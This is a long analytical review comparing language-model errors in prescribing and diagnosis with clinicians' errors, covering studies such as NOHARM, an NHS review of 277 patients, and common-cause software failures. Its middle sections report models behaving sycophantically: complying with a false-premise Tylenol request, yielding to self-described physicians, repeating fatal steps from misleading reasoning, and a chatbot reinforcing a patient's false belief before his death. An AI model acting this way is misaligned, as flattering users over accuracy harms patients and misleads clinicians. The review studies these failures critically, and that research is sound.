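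Three physicians rated every action from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). A system made a severe error if it recommended an action rated 1 or omitted one rated 9. Unless all three physicians rated the harm as severe, the error counted as one grade less severe.

In the first version, from December 2025, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than ten internists. Omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors, and a policy of advising nothing produced 29 severe errors per 100 cases. The 2026 revision tested newer systems on 1,100 tasks, made up of the 100 cases and ten variants of each. The researchers made the variants by changing details that should not affect the advice. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, describes the tasks as 1,100 real clinical cases and gives the earlier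 version's figure of 76.6% as the share of omissions.

In the revised version, individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for advising nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The four clinical tools that look up sources had the lowest error rates. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among these four, so their order means little. Lazarus reports that Doximity's assistant came first and that OpenEvidence's chief executive complained that Doximity had been allowed a retest.

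The revision also included a randomized study of 101 American generalist physicians, who each wrote management plans for six cases. They could use ordinary references but no AI for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and anything they liked for the other two. The researchers marked the plans by the same standard as the models'. Doctors scored higher with access to AI, but still below many AI systems working alone.

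One reason is that the doctors didn't use GPT-5.4 much. Those who consulted it exchanged fewer than two messages per case on average, and they often left out its good recommendations. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and GPT-5.4. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors and AI make complementary errors. That may be true, but most errors in this test are omissions, so merging almost any two reasonable lists would tend to raise the score.

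There are several reasons not to read NOHARM as proof that models are safer than doctors:

- The cases are ones that generalists had already decided to send to a specialist. A test made of questions generalists found difficult will tend to make generalists look worse than they are in ordinary practice.
- Many of the omissions involved counselling or follow-up. A doctor may leave "tell the patient to come back if the rash spreads" out of a written plan and still say it in the room, but the automated marker often counts an unstated action as missing. The doctors and the models did get nearly the same instructions, which limits this problem.
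- Eight language models generated the list of possible actions, though physicians reviewed and rated it. It may therefore include more of the things that models tend to mention than of the things that doctors do.

NOHARM also isn't mainly a test of doses, since its actions include tests, referrals and procedures as well as drugs. A system can receive half credit for recommending the right drug at a different dose or for a different duration. That is reasonable for judging a consultation, but a plan with a badly wrong dose could score better than one that leaves out the drug, even though the wrong dose might be more dangerous.

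### Pharmacists and junior doctors

Reviewing prescriptions is closer to what a hospital might delegate. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) gave 27 pharmacists from three hospitals a closed-book test of 100 questions, and gave the same questions to models released between late 2024 and mid-2025. Some questions were multiple choice, with one or several correct options. The rest described a patient and a prescription, and the test-taker had to name the type of error and propose a remedy.

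| Type of question | Number of questions | Best model | Pharmacists, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct option | 51 | 94% (Grok-4) | 83% to 90% |
| Several correct options | 10 | 80% (Qwen3-235B) | 20% to 23% |
| Written review, score out of 1 | 39 | 0.43 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.25 to 0.32 |

The very large gap in the second row comes from only ten questions, and an answer counted as wrong if it missed even one correct option. With partial credit, the pharmacists scored 0.74 to 0.77 and the leading models scored above 0.92, so the models still did clearly better, but by a much smaller margin. The most senior pharmacists scored no higher than the least senior on this measure, so the questions may not test what pharmacists learn on the job.

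The third row is the most relevant to hospital work, and neither the models nor the pharmacists did well. Any answer that named the wrong type of error scored zero. The prompt gave the models definitions of all 14 types. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 0.23, slightly below the least senior group of pharmacists, so only the better models outperformed the pharmacists.

The questions came from textbooks used to train Chinese pharmacists. Such cases are tidier than real ones, and the models may have seen some of the material in training. The pharmacists also had to answer from memory, while on the job they can look up a dose or call the doctor. Yang and colleagues' results are good evidence that leading models know a lot about prescribing errors, but weaker evidence about whether models or pharmacists would catch more of them in a hospital pharmacy.

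In *SafeMed-R1*, Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) report a smaller study comparing a medical model of the same name that they had built with doctors in their first or second year of residency (postgraduate training). Two senior clinicians and a clinical pharmacist rated anonymous answers from the model and the residents to 30 short cases about medication safety. The model averaged 4.73 out of 5 for medical correctness and the residents 4.53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model scored higher for attention to medication safety, consistency with guidelines and usefulness, with a median of 5 against 4 on each.

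The residents may have chosen treatments about as well as the model but written down fewer precautions. A model can easily list every contraindication and blood test, whereas a resident with other patients waiting will usually write less. Raters might also have recognized the model's style, even without names attached. The developers ran this evaluation themselves, and several of the same researchers worked on the pharmacist comparison, so the two studies are not fully independent.

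### Why a test score is not an error rate on a ward

Observers on wards see nurses give a wrong dose in roughly 1% of opportunities for error, while GPT-5-chat got 35% of its potassium answers wrong even with written rules. These rates don't show how dangerous the model is relative to nurses, because the nurses were mostly giving doses that someone else had chosen. A comparison with doctors who prescribe would also mislead if their cases differed from the model's.

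Test writers choose difficult cases because easy ones don't separate good systems from bad ones, but most orders on a ward are routine. Suppose a model gets 35% of difficult orders wrong and 0.2% of routine ones. If 2% of a ward's orders are difficult, its overall error rate is

0.02 × 35% + 0.98 × 0.2% ≈ 0.9%.

On an intensive care unit where 20% of the orders are difficult, the same model would get about 7% wrong. A hospital can't predict its own figure from the test score alone. It also needs to know its mix of orders and the model's error rate on routine ones, which these studies hardly measured. Even a very low error rate on routine orders would matter, because there are so many of them.

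NOHARM counts a case as a failure if it contains any severe error, and cases have an average of about 42 rated actions. A system that fails in 10% of cases may therefore make a severe error in well under 1% of its decisions. Wu and colleagues warn against reading their rates as the frequency of events in real care. Most of the errors are omissions of advice, and an omission harms the patient only if the doctor also fails to think of the missing advice.

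On a ward, pharmacists and nurses may catch a wrong answer before it harms a patient, so the rate of harm could be much lower than the rate of wrong answers. But answering correctly can be harder on a ward than in a test. In most of these studies, the researchers had already gathered the relevant facts into a short description, whereas a hospital record may contain an outdated weight or two conflicting drug lists.

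Even a single product's score can change with how people use it. Wu and colleagues tested some clinical tools both through an automated connection and by typing in the cases by hand, and all of these tools did worse by hand. The two sets of tests took place at slightly different times, which may explain part of the gap, but an automated score may still overstate how well a tool will do when hospital staff type their questions into a chat window.

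A study could produce a figure comparable with ward error rates by giving a model and the clinicians on duty the same consecutive orders, including easy ones, and counting every wrong dose each made per order. None of these studies did that, nor did Normand and colleagues' study of gpt-oss-120b, although it used real patients' records.

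## Errors by language models that a clinician would not make

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) is the best-known argument that language models make different errors from people. They think the important difference is how weird AI errors are, rather than how frequent or severe they are.

According to the essay, people tend to make mistakes near the limits of what they know. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing. Fatigue and distraction also predictably make human errors more common. In the essay's account, language models make errors that are scattered across topics, state them as confidently as facts, and sometimes give absurd answers, such as advice to eat rocks. The essay covers AI in general and relies on examples rather than measurements, but medical studies offer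 some evidence on all three claims about language models.

### A review of 277 NHS patients

The most detailed account of how a model fails on real patients comes from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Normand and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b the coded records described earlier, without the doctors' written notes. An experienced clinician then judged each problem the model listed and the action it proposed. The researchers deliberately included many patients at high risk of a prescribing problem, so the results don't show how often these problems or errors occur in the general population.

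The clinician found that 206 of the 277 patients had a problem that needed action. The model flagged all 206, so its sensitivity was 100%. It also flagged 12 of the 71 patients who needed no action. Its performance was much worse when the researchers asked for more than a flag:

- For 121 of the 206 patients with a problem, the model identified all the problems correctly.
- For 71 of those 121, it also proposed the right action.
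- For 59 of the 71 patients who needed no action, it correctly proposed none.

The model therefore got everything right for 71 + 59 = 130 patients, or 46.9%. The clinician could see the model's answers while reviewing each record and may have missed the same problems it did, so the 100% figure is probably too high.

The 178 failures mentioned earlier had five main causes:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
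|---|---|---|
| Too much confidence when information was missing | 51 | Advised withholding methotrexate because of an interaction with a painkiller, without consulting a specialist |
| Standard guideline applied without regard to the patient | 49 | Advised restarting every heart drug that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding of how British healthcare works | 30 | Treated two strengths of the same drug as an accidental duplicate |
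| Factual error | 25 | Implied that a brand of angina drug contained a different drug, clopidogrel |
| Right goal, unsafe way of reaching it | 23 | Advised stopping a contraceptive pill before discussing an alternative |

Clinicians also make the first two kinds of error, and the setup encouraged some of these failures. The model was prompted to act decisively, could not request more information, and lacked notes that might have recorded what a frail patient wanted.

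It is harder to imagine a British pharmacist making the duplicate-drug error. A 56-year-old woman had prescriptions for 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, to make up a dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. The model advised stopping the 1.25 mg tablet, which would have cut her dose by a third, even though it had been told in the prompt that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose.

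A clinician judged that 92% of the failures would have caused at most mild harm if someone had followed the advice without further review. One failure could have caused severe harm because the model advised stopping verapamil immediately, without recognizing that the patient was taking it to control their heart rate. The model was mostly reviewing long-term drugs, and the same kinds of error might do more harm in an emergency.

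### Whether the errors are scattered

Models' errors were clustered in both the NHS study and the opioid conversions described earlier, which contradicts the claim that they are spread evenly. In the NHS study, the model's average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.83 for patients taking up to four drugs and 0.65 for those taking 15 or more. In the opioid conversions, each model tended to repeat a similar wrong factor for a given pair of drugs, as a student who had learned the wrong formula would.

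The claim is better supported when a model is given the same case more than once. Normand and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b ten times on each patient's record. On average, a patient's best and worst scores were 0.55 apart, and only 14% of patients got nearly the same score every time. When the model did not flag a patient at first, it flagged them in 37% of later runs. A hospital could therefore predict which patients would be difficult for the model, but not which of its answers about them would be wrong.

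Clinicians also judge the same case differently on different days. No clinicians reviewed these records ten times, so the study can't show how much more the model varied than they would have. But a person's inconsistency often has a cause that a manager can see, such as a long shift, while the model's answers varied even when its input was identical.

Monomil XL, the angina drug in the table, shows both patterns. It is a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, but for three different patients the model's output implied that it contained clopidogrel (which prevents clots), that it was a calcium channel blocker, and that it was an opioid. Someone who had seen the first error couldn't have predicted the second. A pharmacist who didn't recognize the brand would probably look it up.

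### Whether confidence falls when the answer is wrong

The evidence on confidence fits Schneier and Sanders's view better. In the potassium and painkiller tests described earlier, models were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Normand and colleagues also summarize two studies that removed the correct answer from medical test questions. Bedi and colleagues (2025) altered questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam so that the right choice was "None of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, for example from 85% to 60%. The models could answer similar questions, so they may have relied partly on recognizing a familiar pattern. Griot and colleagues (2025) found that models gave confident answers even when none of the options was correct. Students might also do worse on such questions, since people who expect a list to contain the answer tend to pick something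 from it.

Schneier and Sanders' description of human confidence fits errors caused by a lack of knowledge better than it fits slips. A doctor who doesn't know a drug may say so, but someone who makes a slip, like the nurse who typed 88 instead of 8, usually believes they did what they intended. Confidence therefore distinguishes models from clinicians mainly when the clinician would know that they didn't know the answer.

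### Absurd requests and invented drugs

Some of the strangest results come from questions with a false premise. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would recommend a drug as a safer substitute for itself. In an example from Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, a user says that Tylenol has new side effects and asks for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead. Tylenol is acetaminophen, so the note would be useless and possibly harmful.

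The test built on work by Gallifant and colleagues (2024), whose paper described language models as "surprisingly fragile to drug names". It also showed that the models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the models had not learned that the two names meant the same drug.

Chen and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 50 drugs, ranging from very common to fairly rare. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. Llama3-8B complied with 47, and Llama3-70B, the model that refused most often, refused 21. The researchers then added two sentences to the prompt, one permitting refusal and one telling the model to recall what the drug names meant. With this prompt, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the correct reason in 47 of 50 cases.

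Training GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples also worked. The model then refused all 100 similar requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training set, up from 12 before training. But it complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests, so some of the improvement may have come from a greater tendency to refuse requests in general.

A pharmacist would be unlikely to write the Tylenol note, but the researchers didn't test any pharmacists. The premise is also slightly less absurd than it looks, because a brand can have a problem that its generic equivalent doesn't, such as a contaminated batch or a different inactive ingredient. A model might assume the request refers to such a problem, but that wouldn't explain why a reminder about the names changed the answers so much. The more likely explanation is sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user even when the user is wrong.

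*What's in a Name?* tested a related weakness with drugs that don't exist. *What's in a Name?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question about a fictitious drug, with "non-existent drug" as one of the options. The researchers examined 70 responses in which models had treated such a drug as real. In 79% of them, some or all of the information came from real drugs, often because the model had treated the invented name as another name for a real one. (The 79% is a share of the failures, so it doesn't show how often models were fooled.)

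Clinicians use drug names in a similar way. Names ending in "-olol" usually belong to beta blockers, so a doctor who saw an unfamiliar one might guess correctly what the drug did. But a doctor who went on to describe in detail a drug they had never heard of would be making a much stranger error.

Invented facts can also enter a model's answers through a patient's notes. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models repeat or elaborate on fabricated details in clinical prompts. *AI models can spread false medical advice as fact* (Pye, 2026) reports that models can also pass on false recommendations written in medical language, such as drinking milk to soothe bleeding from an inflamed gullet. A tired doctor might also copy a wrong detail from a record, but should recognize that milk does not treat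 bleeding.

### Patients who insist on the wrong diagnosis

Newer models are much better at rejecting some absurd claims. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 written cases. Each model first listed its five most likely diagnoses. Another AI system, playing the patient, then insisted three times that it had a different illness, without reporting any new symptoms. The illness was either a plausible alternative, an unrelated disease, or one the researchers made up, such as "Avernex syndrome".

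| Model | Adopted a plausible wrong diagnosis | Adopted an invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Not listed here | 50.0% |

The first two models powered the free versions of the most widely used consumer chatbots at the time, so they are a better guide to current systems than Gemma-3-27B, which is from 2025. No clinician would diagnose an invented disease because a patient insisted on it, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

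GPT-5.6 Luna often changed its leading diagnosis even when it rejected the invented disease. The leading diagnosis changed in 24% of conversations after the patient insisted on a made-up condition. Across the nine models, it changed more often when a patient expressed mild doubt without suggesting a diagnosis than it did with most patients who proposed one. The models seem to have been reacting to disagreement itself.

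Not all of these changes were for the worse. Many of the cases were difficult, and a model that starts with the wrong diagnosis may be right to reconsider. Manoranjan and colleagues also did not test doctors on the same imaginary patients. Doctors sometimes give in to patients, for example by prescribing an antibiotic they think is unnecessary, but that is different from coming to believe the patient's diagnosis.

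Manoranjan and colleagues describe a case in which a chatbot supported a patient's false belief. In 2025 Joe Riley, who had leukaemia, came to believe from an AI system that he had a rare complication and that his recommended treatment would make it worse. He refused the treatment even after his son obtained opinions from two doctors whose study the system had cited and misdescribed. Riley eventually agreed to it, but too late, and he died of the cancer.

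### Deference to doctors

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested how often five language models accept a user's false medical claim. The models answered 500 questions repeatedly, for 1.2 million trials in all. The user made the claim in one of 48 ways, which varied who they said they were, what evidence they cited and when they made the claim. The models accepted it in 2.5% of trials when it was part of the original question, and in 7.0% when they had already answered correctly and the user then objected.

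After a correct answer, the odds that a model would give in were 2.6 times as high for a self-described physician as for a layperson. Research on double-checking found that junior nurses defer to senior ones in much the same way. But a nurse usually knows the colleague who is speaking, whereas the models could not verify that the user was a physician.

Ping and colleagues also found an effect that seems less human. After giving an answer, a model changed it more often when simply contradicted (8.7%) than when the contradiction was backed by several fabricated sources (5.7%). A clinician would probably take the objection with sources more seriously, at least until they looked up the sources. The models' written reasoning suggests that they examined fake evidence more closely when it came after their answer.

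The model from the NHS study, gpt-oss-120b, gave in less than 1% of the time. Yet it failed often in that study, which suggests that removing sycophancy would leave many other errors. The model also graded all the answers in this test, including its own, though its grades agreed closely with those of human raters.

Whether a model gave in after a correct first answer depended even more on the question than on the model. The odds of giving in were about 16 times as high for a high-risk question as for an average one, and 5.6 times as high for a high-risk model as for an average one. This is further evidence that errors are spread unevenly.

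### When the clinician's reasoning is wrong

A doctor who consults a model often already has a theory. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how much that theory influences the model's answer. They gave 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each model saw a case alone, with an expert's reasoning, and with misleading reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis. They always instructed the model to do its own analysis.

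On average, models included the correct diagnosis in their lists 20.4 percentage points more often when given the expert's reasoning and 5.4 points less often when given the misleading reasoning. The gain overstates how much the models improved, because the expert's list contained the right answer and a model could copy it. The loss ranged from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to zero for Gemini-3-Pro with high reasoning.

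The misleading clinician also proposed harmful next steps, which independent doctors had graded by severity. After seeing them, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal ones at least once in 20 runs. GPT-5 with high reasoning repeated 26%, and Gemini-3-Pro with high reasoning repeated 11%. This is a particular problem for a hospital that wants a second opinion from the model, because the doctor may take a repeated error as independent confirmation.

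A model that is less easily swayed by bad arguments can also reject good ones. Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue with each model about its diagnosis. GPT-4o always accepted the correct diagnosis when the clinician argued for it, but it also abandoned a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible alternative. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 abandoned a correct diagnosis only about 6% to 7% of the time, but they accepted a valid correction in only 26% to 28% of cases. A good colleague would do better than either by changing their mind only when the argument is good, though Lopez and colleagues didn't test whether real doctors do this.

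Adding a sentence in which the clinician admitted to being unsure restored most of the accuracy that three models had lost to misleading reasoning, and kept most of the gain from expert reasoning. Running the same case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers cut the share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32% to 5%, while keeping 73% of the helpful steps.

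Schneier and Sanders suggested asking a model the same question repeatedly, since a machine doesn't get annoyed. The results support this, but only for errors that vary from run to run. Even with the majority rule, GPT-4o repeated about 30% of the potentially fatal steps.

### Changes of tone and gender

A patient who writes "wow, my chest really hurts" should get the same advice as one who describes the same pain plainly. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) rewrote patients' messages to make them more colourful or more hesitant, or to change or remove the patient's gender. Four models and 36 medical students then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. The models changed their recommendations more than the students did.

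In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers repeated the comparison with ten qualified doctors and mostly newer models. On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the majority view of three doctors 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual doctors did (90.5%). Its score fell by 10 points when the messages used more colourful language.

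A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts, which may change the correct answer. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked separately at cases where the doctors' majority view stayed the same. On these, the doctors' average accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while the models' fell by between 1.3 points (MedGemma-27B) and 14.2 points (DeepSeek-R1-32B). But this selection favours the doctors, because it leaves out the cases where their majority view changed. The comparison is therefore better evidence that some models react to tone than of the size of the gap between models and doctors.

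These models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and not every irrelevant detail affects models. When Normand and colleagues added a line to each NHS record giving the patient's ethnicity as White, Asian or Black, gpt-oss-120b's average score was almost the same for all three (0.472, 0.474 and 0.471).

### How to measure error overlap

The studies above don't measure error overlap, or how far a model and a clinician fail on the same cases beyond what chance predicts. A common way to calculate it is kappa:

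kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both decision-makers are right about a case or both are wrong. Take the earlier example of a model and a pharmacist who each get 90 of 100 orders right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The expected agreement is therefore 0.82. Kappa then depends on how many of their ten failures they share:

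| Failures in common | Both right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5 | 85 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

A kappa of 1 means they fail on exactly the same orders, 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance predicts, and a negative value means their errors overlap less than chance predicts.

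A model and a pharmacist can catch more of each other's errors if they fail on different orders. Suppose the model proposes doses and gets ten orders wrong, and the pharmacist stops every error on an order they would have got right themselves. If the pharmacist would have failed on the same ten orders, all ten errors get through, but if they would have failed on only one of them, only one does. Pairing a pharmacist with a model that makes unfamiliar errors could therefore be safer than pairing two pharmacists with the same training. That depends on the pharmacist working out the dose independently, which nurses in the double-checking studies rarely did.

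Kappa counts a case as agreement when the model and the pharmacist are both wrong, even if the model orders ten times too much and the pharmacist ten times too little. It can also be high because some orders are difficult for everyone, even if the model and the pharmacist get them wrong for different reasons.

*MedPerturb* reports kappa for agreement among students and among models, but this does not measure whether students and models failed on the same cases. The data in *Sense and Sensitivity* would be more suitable, since doctors and models answered the same questions. But a vote of doctors decided the correct answers, so a model that was right when most doctors were wrong would be marked wrong.

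### People also anchor and defer

Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that people share some of the models' strange behavior. The wording of a survey question can change people's answers, much as the wording of a prompt changes a model's. Some tricks that make a model break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, also work on people.

The NHS study also offers an estimate of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. From repeated runs, Normand and colleagues calculated that the model would repeat its earlier decision on whether to flag a patient about 87.8% of the time. The clinician, who had seen the model's answers, agreed with those decisions 95.7% of the time. The researchers take the 7.9-point difference as a minimum estimate of anchoring. The estimate is rough, because a model's inconsistency doesn't determine how often a careful reviewer should agree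 with it, but it is plausible that seeing the model's answers made the clinician more likely to agree with them.

In one test, rewriting a case description influenced people more than models. When MedPerturb replaced a standard description with an AI-written dialogue or summary of it, the medical students recommended fewer tests and more care at home, while the models' recommendations didn't shift in this way. The students weren't necessarily wrong to respond, because the rewriting may have removed details that mattered. Even so, a hospital that gives its doctors AI summaries could change their decisions without intending to.

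*BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's objection can contain real evidence, so a model that moves towards the user's view may be updating rationally rather than being sycophantic. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) similarly argues for taking the model's own uncertainty into account. If a cardiologist disagrees with a junior doctor about a heart drug, the junior doctor should usually become less confident. The same argument could justify some of the deference to self-described physicians in Ping and colleagues' study. But it doesn't explain why models still gave in 6.3% of the time when the verified answer was in their instructions and they had already given it.

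A language model can invent part of a patient's history. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) likens this to confirmation bias in a doctor who overlooks symptoms that contradict a diagnosis. The comparison goes too far, because the doctor has ignored something in the record, not added to it. Both errors can lead to the wrong treatment, and a colleague could find either by rereading the notes, but would have to look for invented history in one case and overlooked symptoms in the other.

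### Errors that remain distinctive

Anchoring, deference and sensitivity to wording are therefore weak evidence that models fail in ways that people do not, though some models show them to an extreme degree. A stronger candidate for such a failure is not using a decisive fact that the model has learned or been given, as in the Tylenol note and the ramipril advice.

A test with cancer drugs suggests that this problem persists in models released after 2024. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) reports how models judged treatments for tumours with genetic changes, some of which make a particular drug ineffective. GPT-5 endorsed the drug in 21.8% of cases where the tumour was resistant to it. When the researchers supplied the database entry documenting the resistance, GPT-5 still endorsed the drug in 15.1% of these cases. Seven other models given the same information did so in 6.1% to 23.1% of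 cases.

GPT-5 was one of the better models at telling resistant tumours from the rest, about level with Claude Opus 5. But it recommended a drug the tumour resisted, strongly and without qualification, in 11.9% of cases, more often than the older GPT-4.1 (8.0%). An oncologist might overlook a mutation in a long report or try an unpromising drug when no other treatment was left, but it would be much odder for one to read that a tumour resists a drug and then recommend it without comment. No oncologists took the test, so their rate is unknown.

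Language models can also accept plainly impossible treatments. Mo and colleagues (2026), cited by Manoranjan and colleagues, replaced the treatment in clinical trial evidence with a made-up word, a non-medical object or a toxic substance, among other things. Models accepted all of these, and up to 80% of answers about the toxic substance gave no sign that anything was wrong. A doctor or nurse would almost certainly notice a poison presented as a medicine.

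Errors like that are at least easy for a clinician to recognize. A busy reader is more likely to miss the error in the ramipril advice, because stopping a duplicate prescription is usually sensible. To notice it, the reader would have to add up the doses of the two tablets and know that the doctor wanted that total.

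## How one fault can reach many patients

A pharmacist who mistakes two strengths of ramipril for a duplicate prescription can affect only their own patients. If a language model tends to make the same mistake, it can affect patients at every surgery and hospital that uses the model.

Nuclear engineers have worked for decades on common-cause failures like this, because reactors have several copies of their protection systems in case one breaks. The copies work well against a burnt-out part, since two parts seldom burn out together. But a software error is present in every copy, so one unusual event can disable them all. In *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists identical copies of software as one source of these failures. It warns that testing can miss the underlying defect and that traditional design analysis can't predict how likely the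 failure is.

A language model's answers vary from run to run, but copies of it still share most of their error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports the errors small models made when estimating quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly.

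Those figures compare answers to the same question. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked at answers to different questions and found no detectable clustering of a model's errors when the model drew each answer separately. Clusters appeared when all the questions shared a random seed (the number that starts the model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. So a model that fails on one patient won't necessarily fail on the next, unrelated one. But a hospital will usually give the model the same instructions for every patient, and a mistake in those instructions could affect many of them.

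### The same average with a different spread

Suppose a hospital gives 10,000 doses a month, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, then

mean = 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

standard deviation = √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 3.2

The standard deviation measures how far the monthly count typically strays from the mean. Now suppose there are no independent errors, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each month that a single fault spoils every dose. The mean is still 10, because 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, but

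standard deviation = 10,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 316

| Wrong doses in a month | Chance if errors are independent | Chance with one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005% | 99.9% |
| 1 to 20 | 99.8% | 0 |
| 21 to 9,999 | 0.2% | 0 |
| All 10,000 | Practically 0 | 0.1% |

Real systems fall between these extremes. Many software faults need a particular trigger, like the two leading zeros on the Ivenix pump, and staff would probably notice something before the ten-thousandth wrong dose. For the cases in between, with a correlation of ρ between the errors on any two doses, the standard deviation is

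√(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999 × (1 + 9,999ρ))

Over thousands of doses, even a correlation of 0.01 between errors gives about 32, ten times the figure for independent errors.

This affects what the hospital can learn from a trial run. If errors were independent and occurred once in 1,000 doses, the chance of a month with none would be about 1 in 22,000, so an error-free month would be strong evidence that the true rate was lower. With the shared fault, 999 months in 1,000 are error-free, so one such month is little evidence that the danger is gone. The hospital also has to prepare differently, because a pharmacy that can investigate ten errors a month can probably manage 17, but 10,000 would overwhelm it, and it would need another way to dose patients while the system was off.

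If 1,000 hospitals each use an unrelated system with this kind of fault, on average one of them will have a disaster each month, and the others can help. If all 1,000 use the same program, the fault will cause either no wrong doses in a given month or ten million. The average is 10,000 wrong doses a month in both cases, so a regulator also has to know how many hospitals depend on each product.

Testing can't easily remove this uncertainty. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that statistical methods can't establish the very high reliability such software needs. The NRC instead examines whether a nuclear plant could cope with a common-cause failure. It has traditionally relied on several layers of defence that are different enough that one defect can't defeat them all.

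### The brain scans at Cedars-Sinai

Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles used CT perfusion scans to examine patients who might have had a stroke. From February 2008 to August 2009, 206 patients received too much radiation, on average one every two or three days. AuntMinnie's *FDA CT overdose probe focuses on Cedars-Sinai* gives the dose to the head as 3 to 4 gray (300 to 400 rads), up to eight times the expected 0.5 gray.

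The main suspected cause was a protocol, or stored set of scanner settings, that the hospital had written itself, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Custom CT protocol exposes Cedars-Sinai patients excessive dose*. The hospital blamed a "misunderstanding about an embedded default setting" in a statement quoted in Health Imaging's *Cedars-Sinai explains CT perfusion radiation overexposure*. The manufacturer, GE Healthcare, said its equipment had not malfunctioned. Once the wrong settings were in the protocol, a technologist could follow it correctly and still give an overdose.

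The hospital found the problem only after a patient reported patchy hair loss. In its *Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans* (2010), the FDA pointed out that a smaller overdose, too low to cause visible injury, might never be noticed, even though it could raise the risk of cancer. Staff could have noticed the problem earlier, because the scanner's control panel displays a dose before each scan. The FDA urged staff to check it.

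By October 2010 the FDA knew of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals, with scanners from two manufacturers. It found that neither manufacturer had broken FDA rules and that the scanners did not overexpose patients when staff used them as specified. It also found no evidence that the manufacturers had helped change the hospitals' protocols. The FDA did not explain the cause at each hospital, but since the manufacturers' own settings were safe, staff at several hospitals may have misunderstood their scanners in similar ways.

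### A heart-risk score that was wrong for years

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. British family doctors use the result to help decide whether to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. TPP, a software company, built a QRISK2 calculator into SystmOne, its system for patient records. In April 2016 the company discovered that the calculator could give wrong scores, and that the problem might go back to 2009.

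The formula was sound, but doctors' record systems store each diagnosis as a code, and QRISK2 used a different set of codes from SystmOne. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) explains that some codes were missing from the calculator and others were matched wrongly between the two sets. The calculator could therefore leave out a condition that raises the risk of a heart attack. Geddes explained in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the affected practices, that doctors got the right score if they cleared the form and typed in the details by hand.

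TPP estimated that the fault had affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Most errors were small, and scores could be too high or too low. The main danger was that a score would fall on the wrong side of the treatment threshold, which was 10% by 2016. If a patient's true risk was 10.5% and the screen showed 9.5%, the doctor might not offer a statin. TPP expected only a "handful" of patients to need another appointment for this reason. But if even 1% of scores had crossed the threshold, that would be about 2,600 people. The British medicines regulator, MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to be low.

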